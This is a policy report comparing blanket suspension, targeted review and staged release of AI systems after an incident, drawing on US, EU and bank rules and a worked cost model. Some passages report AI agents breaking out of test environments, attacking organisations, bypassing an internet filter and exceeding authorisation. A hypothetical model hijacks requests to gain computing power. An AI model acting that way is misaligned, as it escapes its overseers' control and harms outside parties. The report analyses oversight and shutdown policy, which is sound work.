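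The words "safely" and "functionality" soften the rule. The duty applies only to the AI function, so the hospital could switch off the alarm's predictions and keep the screen that shows each patient's pulse. OMB doesn't define "safely", but the natural reading is that the hospital should put extra nurses on the ward before switching off the predictions. The year's grace also softened the rule, because agencies, like the chemical companies under REACH, could go on using what they already had while they assembled the evidence.

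Pilot programmes are exempt from the minimum practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies them. The agency should still follow the practices where it can, and people who may interact with the system must be able to opt out where possible. OMB sets no numerical limit on a pilot's size or length. An agency could keep renewing a pilot and run a consequential system for years without the full checks, although the officer would have to keep certifying it in a central record.

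Waivers matter more, because they address Sunstein's objection that a precaution can be as dangerous as the thing it guards against. The chief AI officer may waive a requirement for a particular system after finding in writing that meeting it "would increase risks to safety or rights overall". If the hospital can't find enough nurses to replace the alarm, the officer could waive the missing test and leave the alarm on. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days of granting it, publish a summary of the reasons, and certify every year that the waiver is still valid.

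The officer can also grant a waiver if compliance would be "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". That ground is looser, since it lets an agency keep a risky system because it has come to depend on it. OMB also charges the same officer with promoting AI in the agency. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, describes M-25-21 as a "more flexible, agency-driven model" than the memorandum it replaced. Under this model, how strict the rule is depends on each agency's officer.

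### Fixed tiers in the EU

The EU AI Act leaves less to the organisation using the system. It bans a few practices, imposes heavy duties for high-risk systems, requires some others, such as chatbots, to be identified as AI, and leaves most of the rest alone. A system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of one, that already needs an outside assessment under EU safety law, as many medical devices do. It can also be high-risk because its intended purpose is on a list covering eight fields, including education, employment, public benefits, migration and justice. The duties for these listed uses have yet to begin.

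A provider can take a listed system out of the high-risk tier if the system only performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has finished, looks for patterns in past decisions, or prepares material for someone else's assessment. The provider itself judges whether the exemption applies, but can't use it if the system profiles people, and adding a human reviewer is not enough to qualify. The European Commission gives the example of two chatbots in a benefits office. One gives the case handler facts from the file, such as the applicant's age, and is exempt. The other answers legal questions about the applicant's case and is high-risk, because its answers influence the case handler's decision.

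Martin Ebers, a legal scholar, supports regulating AI by risk but argues that the EU's AI Act doesn't truly do so. One of his main complaints is that the Act doesn't weigh the dangers of AI against the benefits. EU law on medical devices lets a manufacturer show that a device's benefits outweigh its risks, and Ebers finds it unclear whether the AI Act allows the same. This is a serious omission for a decision about suspension, because users lose a system's benefits when it is suspended.

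He also argues that lawmakers chose the categories through political bargaining, with little evidence, and that the list is too broad in some places and too narrow in others. A program that finds duplicate records can fall on the list because a welfare office uses it, and its provider must then document why it deserves an exemption. A health tool that doesn't meet the legal definition of a medical device may escape almost every duty while putting patients at risk. The Commission's draft eases the first problem by naming duplicate detection as a typical exempt task, but the provider must still prove that its program qualifies.

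The Act also has separate rules for general-purpose models, the strictest of which apply to models that could pose "systemic" risks. It presumes that a model is in that group if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, whatever the model is used for. Ebers sees this as a departure from regulating by risk, since the amount of computing is a poor guide to the harm in any given use. He is probably right that the threshold is crude. But lawmakers who had sorted everything else by use still wanted some rule for the models that many uses share, and the same concern is behind the case for blanket suspension.

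### How deeply banks check their models

US banks have no fixed list to consult. For fifteen years they followed guidance known as SR 11-7, which people still cite as current. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other regulators replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The regulators withdrew several related documents the same day, including a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

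Under this approach, a bank decides how thoroughly to validate a model by assessing its materiality, which depends on exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the bank's decisions depend on the model's output, which might be measured by the size of the loan portfolio involved. Purpose is what the model is for, and a model that helps the bank meet a legal requirement ranks higher. The bank also considers how complex the model is and how good its data are.

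A model that values the bank's entire mortgage book would then get a full review, in which independent experts examine its design, compare its predictions with what happened and continue to monitor it. For a model that forecasts customer visits to a branch, it may be enough to record that the model exists and monitor whether the bank comes to rely on it more. The regulators also warn that a sound model can be high-risk if somebody misuses it.

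A bank usually validates a model before using it. It may start earlier if the business need is urgent, provided that it pays close attention to the model's limitations, discloses them to the relevant people, and considers controls such as capping the model's use or monitoring it more closely. For the hospital, the equivalent would be to leave the ward alarm on but have nurses check the high-risk patients every hour, which a policy that offers only "on" and "off" would not allow.

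The regulators also want banks to assess risk across all their models together, including cases where several rely on the same data, assumptions or methods and could fail at the same time. So a review organised by role can still include a check for shared defects. The minimum practices in M-25-21 apply to one use at a time and include no comparable step.

The bank approach is less suitable for protecting the public for two reasons. The regulators define model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, so harm to a family wrongly refused a mortgage may hardly count. The guidance is also not enforceable, and regulators say they will not criticise a bank for departing from it, although they can still act if poor handling of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

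### One assistant under three sets of rules

The three designs can lead to different decisions about the same software. Suppose a generative AI assistant summarizes a case file of perhaps two hundred pages in two pages for the person who will decide the case. Nobody has checked how often it leaves out something important.

In a US federal benefits office, the assistant helps officials decide on claims, and that use is on OMB's list. The summary is probably not a principal basis for the decision if officials read the medical reports themselves and use it to find their way around them, but it probably is if they read only the two pages before deciding. The office would then have to stop using the unchecked assistant, unless it had a waiver or was running a pilot. Two offices with identical software could therefore get opposite answers, and one office could get a different answer in a busy month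 if its officials relied more on the summary.

The European Commission's draft covers an almost identical system, an assistant that summarises medical reports for a case handler deciding on healthcare benefits. The assistant falls within a listed use but is exempt because it only summarises and the case handler must review the relevant information in the reports. The Commission exempts it even though the case handler in its example uses the summaries "as the basis for their decision". Under M-25-21, that would be a strong reason to call the assistant high-impact.

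The difference arises because OMB asks agencies what the output does in their decisions, while the EU classifies a system by the purpose its provider intended. If the provider's instructions tell case handlers to read the reports and they gradually stop doing so, the assistant is doing a more dangerous job than the one its provider assessed. It probably still remains exempt under the EU rules, unless an authority concludes that the office has given it a new purpose.

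In Europe, small changes to the assistant can matter more than changes in how people use it. An assistant that neutrally summarises an asylum interview is exempt, but it loses the exemption if it also comments on whether the applicant is believable or connects her statements to the legal test for asylum. The Commission says that a tool that picks out or summarises the key arguments for a judge could also be high-risk. If the summary feeds another program that scores the claim, the two count as one system, and the summariser can't be exempted separately.

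In a bank, the assistant might summarise loan applications. The 2026 guidance doesn't cover this use, because the regulators left out generative AI, calling it "novel and rapidly evolving". They expect the bank's own risk management to determine suitable controls. A bank could still choose to apply the same reasoning, though no regulator's guidance on models calls for it. It might validate the assistant thoroughly before using it on large commercial loans, and let staff try it on small ones with a limit on the amount.

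| | M-25-21 | EU AI Act, as the draft guidelines read it | US bank guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| What decides the answer | How far officials rely on the summary | The provider's intended purpose, and whether the summary is neutral | The bank's own policy, since generative AI is outside the guidance |
| The decision-maker also reads the file | Probably not high-impact | Exempt | Up to the bank |
| The decision-maker reads only the summary | Probably high-impact | Probably still exempt | Up to the bank |
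| Nobody has checked the assistant | It stops if it is high-impact, unless a waiver or pilot applies | It keeps running while exempt | Up to the bank |

M-25-21 gives the best answer here, because an omission in the summary can cost a claimant money only if the official relies on the summary. M-25-21 is also the hardest to apply, because the agency has to know what its officials read.

### Dangers that nobody listed

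Any list of dangerous uses is limited to what its writers could imagine at the time. The hospital's network tool doesn't fit neatly into any of OMB's fifteen entries. It doesn't diagnose patients or make decisions about anyone's rights, but it could disable the computers on every ward.

Defenders of targeted review reply that the categories can be left open. OMB tells agencies that its list is not exhaustive and that the general definition determines which uses are high-impact. Under that definition, a tool whose actions significantly affect health and safety is high-impact even if it isn't listed. The EU's list is exhaustive, so a new kind of use stays outside it until the Commission adds it. When adding a use, the Commission must consider its benefits as well as its harms, which partly answers Ebers's complaint.

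The other part of the reply is reassessment, which agencies have to carry out both on a regular schedule and after a significant change to a system or the way people use it. If the letter-writing tool became able to book operations, the hospital would have to reconsider whether the tool was high-impact. Banks that set a model aside as immaterial should still monitor whether it becomes material.

An open definition only helps if somebody applies it, and the people best placed to notice that a tool has become dangerous are often the ones who would have to do the extra work. Reassessing roles also does little about dangers unrelated to role. M-25-21's definition of risk leaves out the privacy and security of the data that people enter into an AI system, which other federal rules cover. Data privacy and security were the Department of Homeland Security's main worry about DeepSeek. A review of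 high-impact uses would probably have missed an official who typed confidential material into a DeepSeek chatbot to tidy up a letter, because the use itself was trivial.

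## The case for a short suspension followed by staged release

The hospital will probably know much more about the fault a week after the first night. Under a third policy, it would therefore stop nearly every AI tool while it knows little, then switch the tools back on as it learns more, in an order that depends on what each one does.

In the earlier example, the hospital lost 1,640 working days of service under blanket suspension and 30 under targeted review. Under the third policy, all forty tools stop, and the same team first checks the five that influence treatment. After five days, the developer has traced the fault well enough for the other thirty-five to return with limits. The hospital loses 30 days of service on the five and 175 on the rest, for a total of 205. In exchange, no unchecked tool runs during the week when nobody can describe the fault.

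The thirty-five tools are still unverified when they return to service, but the hospital's concern about them is much narrower. On the first night, the fault could have been a hidden instruction that made every tool dangerous. If the developer finds that the model misreads figures in long tables, the hospital can judge that appointment letters are safe enough to resume but drug charts are not. This only works if somebody finds the fault quickly. Otherwise, the hospital must either keep the tools off and accept the harm of a blanket suspension, or release them knowing little more than it did at the start.

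Even a suspension this broad needs exceptions from the first hour, such as the ward alarm if there aren't enough nurses to replace it. So the staff must know that night which tools patients can't do without. Under targeted review, they would also have to judge the rest of the forty tools.

### From rate limits to shutdown

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sorts the many options a developer has between leaving a model alone and switching it off into five kinds. The paper is for companies that offer a model through their own servers and so control who can use it.

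| Kind of measure | What the developer might do | What the hospital would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on users | Block certain accounts, or admit only those on an approved list | Its tools keep working if it is on the list |
| Limits on rate | Cap the number of prompts, users or applications | Tools slow down or stop at busy times |
| Limits on functions | Shorten the text the model can take in, filter its outputs, or stop it from carrying out tasks by itself | A tool that summarises long files may fail, while the letter-writer hardly changes |
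| Limits on uses | Bar high-stakes uses, or cut the model off from other software | The network tool can no longer change settings |
| Shutdown | Withdraw the model, cut its power, destroy it, or bar its return until an independent review approves | All forty tools stop |

The most important part of staged release is the list of approved customers, because it lets a developer cut off almost everyone and still serve those who would suffer most from losing access. O'Brien and colleagues imagine a company that raises its hourly cap on prompts. Users find they can now run autonomous agents on the model, and some of those agents try to destabilise a small country's government and steal computer chip designs. The company restores the old cap for everyone except customers it approved in advance, such as emergency services. It lifts the cap several months later, after identifying the culprits. A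 hospital that relied on such a model would want to be approved before an incident occurred.

An approved list is a weaker defence in the paper's other two scenarios. In one, attackers get past a model's filters and extract instructions for making airborne rabies. The company decides against keeping its approved customers connected because the attackers could break into those customers' accounts. In the other, the model hijacks users' requests to gain computing power, and approved customers still receive wrong answers about 15 per cent of the time. The list protects against dangerous users as long as they can't get onto it, but it does much less against a defect in the model, which is what the hospital fears.

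None of these measures affects copies that the developer doesn't control. O'Brien and colleagues exclude open models for this reason. A DeepSeek model that a contractor has downloaded, for example, will keep running no matter what DeepSeek does.

### What has to be ready beforehand

A developer that starts planning on the night of an incident will probably be able to carry out only the crudest measure. O'Brien and colleagues want developers to agree on a fallback in advance with any customer whose service people depend on for their safety, such as an older model, ordinary software or human staff, and to write it into the contract. Many contracts also promise customers a minimum amount of running time. Without an exception for emergencies, that promise puts pressure on the developer to bring a dangerous model back early.

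The developer also needs thresholds that trigger action and a written plan that names who decides. In the hijacking scenario, an automatic rule cuts off most users once more than 3 per cent of answers draw complaints. By five in the morning the security team has worked out that something has hacked the service. The chief executive is asleep, so the team's leader shuts the model down on her own authority, as the plan allows. O'Brien and colleagues compare this with the cord that any Toyota production worker can pull to stop the line.

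They would normally start with mild measures and save shutdown for serious cases, because staff learn to ignore a trigger that fires too often. The third policy starts with shutdown. The two approaches conflict less than they seem to, since in the hijacking scenario the team goes straight to a shutdown, partly because it doesn't know the cause. A developer can begin with a filter when the misuse is familiar, but has no way to tell whether a filter would help with an unexplained fault.

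Companies may also become less willing to stop a model as more customers build on it. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days, before many people relied on either. Most of the hospital's tools have been in place far longer.

O'Brien and colleagues ask for extensive testing before a restart, ideally with outsiders, and for an "extremely high bar" where a model has proved capable of causing a catastrophe. They leave open exactly what a developer should have to prove, and what should happen if it can't fix the fault. Clinical trials, one of their examples, offer a partial answer. AstraZeneca, Johnson & Johnson and Eli Lilly each paused Covid-19 trials in 2020 after a participant fell ill, without knowing whether the treatment was responsible. In such cases an independent safety board investigates and may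 recommend restarting, staying stopped, or restarting slowly with more tests. Regulators then decide. The process can be slow, and for one trial AstraZeneca needed approval from regulators in five countries.

*Coordinated Pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, appeared soon after *Deployment Corrections* and deals with faults that affect more than one company. It proposes that when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses certain work and notifies its rivals, who pause related work too. Everyone resumes after meeting safety thresholds. This would remove the advantage that a less careful rival gains when one company stops alone, but the companies would have to agree on what counts as a failed test and might break competition law.

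The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, sets short deadlines for reporting serious incidents. A developer that signs it agrees to notify the authorities within two days if its model may have contributed to a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and within five days if it may have contributed to a serious cybersecurity breach.

### Who may order a stop

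The hospital can act within an hour, but a public authority usually has to show grounds before stopping someone else's system. Under Article 79 of the EU AI Act, a national authority must first evaluate a suspect system. If the system breaks the rules, the company then has up to 15 working days to correct, withdraw or recall it. If the authority has to impose its own provisional measures, other member states and the European Commission have three months to object.

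Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. It can also make a milder request, for measures to reduce a danger, if its own evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. The Commission may first open a structured dialogue with the developer, and it can make any commitments offered there binding. A developer that refuses a request risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers suit the second half of the third policy, when officials have evidence and can fit the measure to it, but they are too slow to use on the first night.

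California's first attempt left the decision to shut down a model to its developer. SB 1047, which the state legislature passed in August 2024, would have required developers of the largest models, before they began training, to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training and every copy under their control. Each developer had to set out when it would shut a model down and, when shutting down, take into account "as appropriate" the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. This clause allowed for the harm a shutdown can do, which the US order against DeepSeek largely left to each agency to raise. But the bill didn't specify how much disruption should count against stopping, and a developer reluctant to lose revenue could have used the clause as an excuse to keep running. State officials could not have ordered a shutdown themselves, though the Attorney General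 could have asked a court for one.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that it judged models by their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in high-risk settings. A supporter of targeted review would make the same objection. A California State Assembly analysis of a later bill quotes his veto message, in which he also asked for rules based on an empirical study of where AI was heading. He then set up a working group led by Fei-Fei Li, a prominent opponent of the bill, and two others, according to TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of ‘Irreversible Harms’*. In 2025 he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents but gives the state no control over their models.

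Newsom changed his position after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and attacked other organisations. On 18 September 2026 he ordered state agencies to recommend a "kill switch" and other measures, some of them from the bill he had vetoed, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). In response, the state's Government Operations Agency prepared *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* with its emergency services office and four outside experts. Newsom presented the report on 18 November.

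UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* describes a proposal that would let officials order a developer to halt a model if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control. The order would take effect immediately, but the developer could challenge it and ask a court to suspend it in the meantime. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that would remove the threat, and rescind the order once the imminent danger had passed. The emergency services office would then investigate and update the state's safety guidance.

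Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* explains that California would step in only if the developer could not or would not contain the danger, with a complete shutdown as the last resort. Developers would prepare containment plans with their cloud providers, covering how to stop training, disable agents and restrict access. Independent testers would regularly check that a model could not resist a shutdown or copy itself to other servers. Developers would have 48 hours to report a serious incident instead of 15 days, and 24 hours if a catastrophe was imminent. The plan's drafters also concede that models already running on independent servers are hard to stop.

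| | EU, a single system | EU, a general-purpose model | SB 1047 (vetoed) | California's 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A national authority | The European Commission | The developer | State officials, if the developer fails to act |
| What they need | An evaluation that finds a breach | For risk measures, an evaluation that raises serious concern | Conditions the developer has written for itself | Compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or loss of control |
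| How far it goes | Correction, restriction, withdrawal or recall | Risk reduction, restriction, withdrawal or recall | All training and copies the developer controls | The least restrictive sufficient measure |
| What ends it | Compliance, or a finding that the measure was unjustified | No set condition | The developer's decision | The end of the imminent danger, or a court |

California's proposal comes closest to the third policy, because the order works immediately and has a stated end. But the least-restrictive test is hardest to meet on the first night, when officials who don't yet know what the fault is will struggle to show that a filter or a smaller user limit wouldn't be enough. Courts could allow for this by requiring only a reasonable judgement on the evidence available at the time, and by expecting officials to narrow the order as they learn more. If courts insist on more, officials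 won't be able to suspend a system until they have the facts that a short suspension is supposed to give them time to find.

The proposal would also do little for the hospital. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the proposal covers only catastrophic risk, which state law defines as a single event that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage through a cyberattack or an autonomous system. A faulty alarm that harms one patient at a time on many wards would probably never qualify. A limit this high is reasonable when officials can switch off a model that thousands of organisations depend on, but it leaves most broad first-night stops to the developers and operators. The recommendations also aren't law. Legislators could introduce bills from 7 December to enact them, and Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect,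 has promised to move quickly on "real shutdown authority".

### What OpenAI and Anthropic paused in 2026

Two developers had already tried pausing some of their own work. On 7 August OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the "critical" level of danger in the company's safety framework. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter new controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). By implication, work that met the controls could continue, so this first measure already included a condition for release.

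On 18 August, a month after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI announced a broader measure, a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, that prepares its latest models for release (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). The pause, as described, did not cover other kinds of training. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company's largest planned run of frontier reinforcement learning stayed on hold until 28 August.

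OpenAI then released Astra itself in stages. From 3 September it gave access to a limited set of organisations, with paying ChatGPT users to follow over the next few days. The public version refuses advanced requests about hacking, and OpenAI restricted the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. In O'Brien and colleagues' terms, this combined a limit on users with a limit on functions.

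On 20 September an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs bypassed a filter meant to keep it off the internet and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), it said it would also pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, where inference means running a finished model. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI's statement could cover all training of those models or only training in which they use tools, and the press mostly took it the first way. On either reading, OpenAI limited the pause both by model and by tool use, since less capable models could carry on and the most capable ones could still be used for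 plain conversation without tools.

OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place. It set no date and specified no test, and OpenAI itself would decide whether the condition was met. A few days later, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company had dropped the planned October release of its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorisation.

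Anthropic's measures were narrower. In July it disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured security tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, it said it had halted cyber evaluations by outside parties and paused its higher-risk training environments (simulated settings in which a model practises a task) for several weeks. Lower-risk environments stayed open, so Anthropic sorted its training by risk from the start, as a targeted review would. But halting the outside evaluations removed one of the ways to find out whether the models were safe.

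These pauses are limited evidence for the third policy. They show that a large developer can stop valuable work quickly and restart it in parts. But almost everything the companies stopped was their own research and testing, so they bore most of the losses themselves, and no hospital ward went without an alarm. The decision would be much harder for an operator of tools that patients depend on.

### How a suspension ends

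Critics say that temporary measures often don't stay temporary. In June 1999 several EU governments said they would block approvals of new genetically modified crops until there were stricter rules on labelling and tracing. The EU approved none until May 2004. A World Trade Organization panel later found that this informal moratorium had caused undue delay. Officials have a reason to keep a ban in place, because they will be blamed if something goes wrong after they lift it but are rarely blamed for harm that the banned product would have prevented.

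A developer that pauses its own work faces pressure to resume. O'Brien and colleagues point out that customers may move to a competitor during a long stoppage, and that a less cautious company gains from the delay. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August, and the agent got past the internet filter twenty-three days later. OpenAI's safeguards after the August pause therefore failed to contain every agent it was training. The agent may have been in a different run, however, and the timing doesn't prove that OpenAI restarted for commercial reasons.

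Defenders of short suspensions reply that the order should have an expiry date and that whoever issues it should publish the conditions for release at the start. Italy's data protection authority did something close to this with ChatGPT. At the end of March 2023, it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked the service there. On 12 April the authority published its requirements, most of them due by the end of the month. OpenAI met enough of them to restore the service on 28 April, and the authority let it finish its age-checking system later. The conditions concerned privacy notices, users' rights and age checks, which an official can confirm fairly easily, whereas it is much harder to confirm that a model has stopped trying to escape.

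Someone must also judge whether the published conditions have been met, and must be able to say no without losing work. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories so that they keep getting work. The California report suggests that the state could assign auditors to developers, and that it should license auditors and be able to revoke the licence of any that lost their independence. Both ideas would help, but only if there are enough competent auditors.

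A suspension may expire before anybody has found the fault. If every tool comes back on at that point, a vendor can wait out the suspension, but if every tool stays off, the expiry date has no effect. The hospital can avoid both problems by deciding on the first night what will happen to each tool if the fault hasn't been found by the expiry date. The letter-writing tool comes back on, with a clerk reading each letter before it goes out. The network tool stays off, and technicians keep doing its work. If the ward alarm is off and nurses are covering for it, a named doctor has to decide whether they can keep doing so, and sign the decision.

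## When each policy reduces more risk: a worked comparison

Counting the days of service that the hospital loses under each policy leaves out the harm a faulty tool does while it stays on. A small model can compare lost service and harm on one scale. The model was built for this report with invented numbers, so it can show what the choice depends on but not how dangerous real systems are.

### A hundred systems and one reviewer

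Suppose a regional health service runs a hundred unverified AI systems. Ten are critical, such as software that helps decide treatment, and ninety are minor, such as a letter-writing tool. Each system is independently faulty with probability *p*. Each week, every system gives *b* points of benefit, and a faulty one also does *h* points of harm. The points could stand for money, staff time or injuries, as long as the service measures harm and benefit on the same scale.

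A running system is then worth *b* − *p* × *h* a week on average, and a stopped one is worth nothing. So the service should stop a system while it waits for its check if

*p* × *h* > *b*

| Points a week, with *p* = 5% | Critical system | Minor system |
|---|---|---|
| Harm if faulty, *h* | 1,000 | 40 |
| Benefit, *b* | 20 | 10 |
| Expected harm, *p* × *h* | 50 | 2 |
| Cost of waiting if it runs, *p*(*h* − *b*) | 49 | 1.5 |
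| Cost of waiting if it is stopped, (1 − *p*)*b* | 19 | 9.5 |

The last two rows compare each choice with what the service would do if it already knew which systems were faulty. It would stop those and run the rest. The only possible mistakes are leaving a faulty system on, which loses *h* − *b* a week, and stopping a sound one, which loses *b* a week. At 5 per cent, the service does best to stop the critical systems and leave the minor ones running.

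### Which system to check first

The service has one reviewer, who needs a week for each system, so the last system waits a hundred weeks. *Various optimizers for single‐stage production* (Smith, 1956) is usually credited with a rule for ordering such a queue. Under this rule, the reviewer divides the harm from each week a system waits by the number of weeks its review takes, and starts with the system that has the highest result.

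Suppose systems A and B are next to each other in the queue, and each does a certain amount of harm for every week it waits. If A goes first, the harm from B's wait is B's weekly harm times the length of A's review. If B goes first, the harm from A's wait is A's weekly harm times the length of B's review. Putting A first therefore does less harm exactly when A's weekly harm divided by its review length is higher than B's. Any queue that breaks this rule has two neighbours in the wrong order, and swapping them lowers the total harm.

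Here every review takes a week, so the critical systems are reviewed first under all three policies. They wait an average of 5.5 weeks, including the week of review.

| Total cost of waiting | Critical systems first | Random order |
|---|---|---|
| Stop everything | 48,500 | 52,800 |
| Stop only the critical systems | 8,500 | 16,400 |
| Stop nothing | 10,200 | 31,600 |

Stopping every system prevents the most harm from faulty systems, since none of them runs. Compared with stopping only the critical ones, it avoids about 10,000 more points of expected harm but gives up about 50,000 points of benefit, because each minor system has an expected harm of 2 and a benefit of 10. Stopping the minor systems is therefore worthwhile only if a point of harm counts for more than five points of benefit.

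The order of review can matter more than the decision to suspend. A service that suspends nothing but reviews the critical systems first loses 10,200 points, less than one that suspends the critical systems and then reviews in random order. If a service suspends everything, reviewing in random order instead of starting with the critical systems raises their average wait from 5.5 weeks to 50.5. The total loss hardly rises, because the critical systems do no harm while suspended and the minor systems already account for 82 per cent of the weekly loss from waiting.

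A simulation with AI agents gives some support for ordering the queue by risk. In *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias* (2026), agents allocated scarce resources and an auditor looked for biased decisions. When the auditor could review only one case per turn, its coverage fell from 100 to 65.6 per cent, although it judged the cases it reviewed as well as before. Moving the riskiest-looking decisions to the front of the queue recovered most of the lost coverage without adding capacity.

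Critical systems are often harder to check. Under a blanket suspension, a critical system adds 19 points a week while it waits and a minor one adds 9.5, so Smith's rule puts the minor systems first if a critical review takes more than two weeks. The critical systems could then stay off for about two years. Under a targeted review, the minor systems keep running and add only 1.5 points a week each. Their reviews are therefore less urgent, and the critical systems stay first unless their reviews take more than about twelve and a half weeks.

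Nobody knows exactly how long a review will take. If only the averages are known, ordering by average duration is still the best a single reviewer can do, according to *Generalizing the Kawaguchi-Kyan bound to stochastic parallel machine scheduling* (2018). For cases where the estimates are wrong, Ayalon and Cohen (2026) proved in *The Exact Robustness of Smith's Rule with Predicted Processing Times* that if true durations lie between the estimate and α times the estimate, the queue's total risk is at most √α times the minimum. If the reviewer may be off by a factor of two in either direction, α is 4 and the risk is at most twice the minimum. No fixed rule can guarantee better unless the reviewer can interrupt one check to start another. For a team of reviewers, when durations are known, the rule leads to at most about 21 per cent more risk than the best schedule. Bad estimates of duration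 are therefore a tolerable problem, at least compared with a random queue, which triples the risk of stopping nothing.

### How likely a fault has to be

The same inequality gives the range of probabilities in which each policy is best. The service should stop a system when *p* exceeds *b*/*h*, which is 20/1,000 (2 per cent) for a critical system and 10/40 (25 per cent) for a minor one. Below 2 per cent it should leave everything on. Between 2 and 25 per cent it should stop only the critical systems, and above 25 per cent it should stop everything, even though it knows exactly what each system does.

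If the service can't tell which systems are critical, it has to treat all hundred alike. Their average harm if faulty is 136 points a week and their average benefit is 11, so it should stop everything once *p* passes 11/136, or about 8.1 per cent. In this example, ignorance of roles is a reason to stop, as supporters of blanket suspension often argue, only when *p* is between 8.1 and 25 per cent. From 2 to 8.1 per cent, the best single order is to leave everything running, including ten systems that ought to be off.

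Finding out each system's role can greatly reduce the loss. At 5 per cent, a service that doesn't know the roles does best to run everything and review at random, which loses 31,600 points. If it knew them, it would lose 8,500. Suppose the reviewer first spends some weeks establishing what each system does, while everything stays on and the service loses 625 points a week. The survey reduces the total loss even if it takes thirty-six weeks, provided that it identifies the roles correctly.

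Some of the ninety "minor" systems may really be critical. If nobody can say which, then at 5 per cent, stopping the whole group reduces risk on balance once about 21 per cent of it, or nineteen systems, is mislabelled. That would mean the service had overlooked nearly twice as many critical systems as it had found. The next section considers whether real inventories are that bad.

If *p* changes over time, these thresholds lead to a staged release. Just after an incident, the service might estimate *p* at 30 per cent and stop everything. If a week of tests lowers the estimate to 5 per cent, it can restart the minor systems but keep the critical ones off until they pass their own checks or *p* falls below 2 per cent.

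If *p* was instead 5 per cent all along, and the service stopped the minor systems only because it was unsure of that, each week of their suspension causes 720 points more harm than leaving them on. A one-week stop followed by targeted review causes about 9,300 points of harm in total, still less than stopping nothing. If the stop lasts more than a little over two weeks, the total is higher than for stopping nothing. The first week is worthwhile if it removes more than 720 points of expected harm that the estimates left out, which is equal to a 1 per cent chance of a disaster causing 72,000 points of harm.

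In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), the economists Acemoglu and Lensman found a similar pattern for a whole economy. In their model, a new technology may turn out to be harmful, and some sectors that have adopted it by then cannot switch back. A sector should adopt it only when the immediate gain exceeds the expected irreversible loss. As time passes without a disaster, the estimated risk falls and sectors adopt the technology, starting with the least dangerous. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that if a regulator can't set a separate tax for each sector, it may help to bar the technology from the most dangerous sectors until the risk is low enough.

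### When one fault reaches many systems

The health service's systems might share an AI model, in which case a fault would affect all of them or none. That alone doesn't change the expected harm. A 5 per cent chance that all ninety minor systems are faulty comes to 180 points a week, the same as ninety separate 5 per cent chances. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a disaster also strikes every sector that uses the technology, but the total damage is the sum of the damage in each sector, so the best policy still sorts sectors by how much harm each would do.

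A shared fault does change how much one check can reveal. If one review were enough to settle the question for all hundred systems, the wait would last a week. The loss would be 1,045 points if everything stopped, 325 if only the critical systems stopped, and 625 if nothing stopped. The ranking is the same as before, but a blanket suspension now loses only 720 points more than a targeted one, down from about 40,000. A shared fault that testers can find quickly therefore makes a short blanket suspension much easier to defend.

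The case for stopping more systems gets stronger if harm grows faster than the number of systems that fail. A clerk can work around one faulty booking tool, but if the booking, letter and stock tools all fail in the same week, the clerks who would have covered for one are busy with another. Suppose the critical systems are off, and each minor system that fails does 40 points of harm a week, plus 3.2 points for every pair that fails together. With all ninety minor systems running, a shared fault would then do about 16,400 points of harm a week, compared with 3,600 if the pairs added nothing.

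The service should keep switching systems on until the next one's expected harm equals its benefit. With *n* already running, one more adds 40 + 3.2*n* points of harm if the fault is real. If the chance of that is 5 per cent, the expected harm is less than the benefit of 10 points only while *n* is below 50. Running about fifty of the ninety systems gives the service 204 points a week after expected harm, compared with 79 for running them all and zero for stopping them all. This kind of shared defect is therefore a reason to limit how many systems built on one model run at once, or to move some of them to another model. It doesn't justify stopping them all, because few systems can fail together when only a few are running.

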